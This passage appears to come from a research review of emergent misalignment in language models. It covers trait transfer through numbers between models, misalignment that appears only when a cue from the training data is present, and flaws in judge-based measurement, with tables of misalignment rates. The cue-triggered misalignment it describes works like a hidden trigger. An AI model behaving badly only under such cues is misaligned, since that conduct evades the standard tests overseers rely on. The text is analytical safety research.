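In OLMo, shared training text mattered at least as much as shared initial weights for passing traits between models. Models that learn from similar text may develop similar links between numbers and other concepts, which would let some traits pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that the two models must start from the same weights, unless training on similar data produces the necessary structures by itself.

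Researchers also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. Earlier work found that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often the teacher used it, which removed any information in the order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. They also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning and the simplest form of gradient descent, which suggests that the effect does not depend on LoRA or more elaborate training algorithms.

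### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A behaviour can also seem not to have spread because the test questions are too unlike the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of bad and good examples, then asked the usual eight questions, both in their standard form and reworded to include a cue from the training data. For instance, one dataset contained recipes that were poisonous only if they included fish, so the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

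| Training | Model | Standard form | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0 | 8.7 (fishing trip) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | close to 0 | 0.4 |
| Vulnerable code that users had asked for | GPT-4.1 | close to 0 | 7.1 |

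For the mixtures with insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, the models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. Training on helpful chats afterwards worked better than mixing them in. It left little misalignment even with the cue.

In the original insecure-code experiment, models trained on insecure code that users had requested seemed to stay well behaved. GPT-4.1 trained this way did become misaligned (last row), but only when the test question mentioned preparing material for a class, as many of the training requests had. In GPT-4o, the misalignment rate with this cue was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the cue. So the users' stated reasons limited where misalignment appeared in GPT-4.1, but didn't remove it.

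Mixing in safe examples may limit misalignment the way discrimination training narrows a pigeon's generalization gradient, but a model can also confine its misalignment to a context without seeing any safe examples. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice, with a request in every prompt to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of general questions when the prompt included that request, and to at most 1% when it didn't.

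Rewording the request weakened the effect in Qwen2.5-14B but did not eliminate it. The rate fell from 21.8% to 11.2% with a close paraphrase and to 10.0% with a vaguer one. Saxena concludes that the model responds to the cue's meaning. But both paraphrases still named the start and end tags, so shared words could explain the result equally well, as they seem to in the Hitler experiment.

Similarity explains most of these results once the tests cover the right range. Using only standard questions is like testing a pigeon on a single colour far from the one it learned. If the pigeon doesn't peck, it may have learned nothing, or its response may fall so steeply with distance that it reaches zero before that colour. To tell these apart, researchers need to test at several distances, including very close to the training data, and vary one feature at a time, such as subject, task, format or system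 prompt. They should also look at each question separately. When Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o what it would wish for, misalignment under the coding prompt sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose, although the average over all eight questions increased.

A single distance may also be too crude to predict how a small change to a prompt affects the answer. Li and colleagues paraphrased their test prompts or added random tokens to them. Distance from the training data, which had predicted broad differences between prompts, did not predict how these changes affected misalignment. A direction in activation space did, but they had fitted it to the fine-tuned models' own answers. The direction of a change therefore seems to matter as well as its size, and nobody has yet shown how to find that direction before training.

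### Doubts about the measurements

Some critics question how well researchers measure emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then trained the model alternately on safe and risky advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and this difference had made the realignment look permanent. Once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again.

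The same study looked for a sudden internal change when misalignment begins, which earlier research had reported. The direction of the weight updates turned sharply at around step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later rounds of training. This counts against using such a turn as a warning sign. There may still be a consistent internal change that the study missed, because it tracked only the adapter's weights and the size of the gradients, and didn't look for a direction like those found in other misaligned models.

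Misalignment rates also depend on details of the scoring other than the judge's instructions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers using different judge models and different treatment of scores exactly on the cut-off, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticise studies that use fewer than ten questions, and judge instructions that include leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". Judges and people agree only moderately on individual answers. When Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, the rank correlation with their judge was 0.60. Agreement may depend on the behaviour and the judge. For hallucination, Domingues and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement with human labels of 0.71 for one judge and 0.89 for another, with wide margins of error.

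Tests of spread can also count answers that are still about the training subject. One of the eight standard questions asks how to make money quickly, and a model trained on risky financial advice will probably answer it badly. If the model failed on that question every time and on no other, it would score 12.5% without having generalized beyond finance. Orgad and colleagues therefore exclude any answer related to the training subject. Overlap between the questions and the training subject may help explain why Saxena's models trained on finance gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time even without the cue, though Saxena attributes this to how widely financial ideas appear in general knowledge.

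Gupta and colleagues also argue that unusual training data may weaken a model's safety training even if nothing in the data is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time when they fine-tuned it on unpopular tastes, and 4.5% of the time when they fine-tuned it on toilet humour instead. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data might therefore have little to do with the harmful content. A forecast of emergent misalignment should do better than one based only on how unusual the data are.

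Other experiments answer part of this criticism. Saxena found misalignment in three model families, and the decline with distance that Li and colleagues found doesn't depend on the eight standard questions. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the fish-recipe result, because the model trained with 20% poisonous recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code that users had requested, but not after training on secure code. A lenient or harsh judge can't easily explain that difference, since the researchers used the same questions, cues and judges for both and trained seven models on each dataset. The evidence that the effect exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size in any one experiment.
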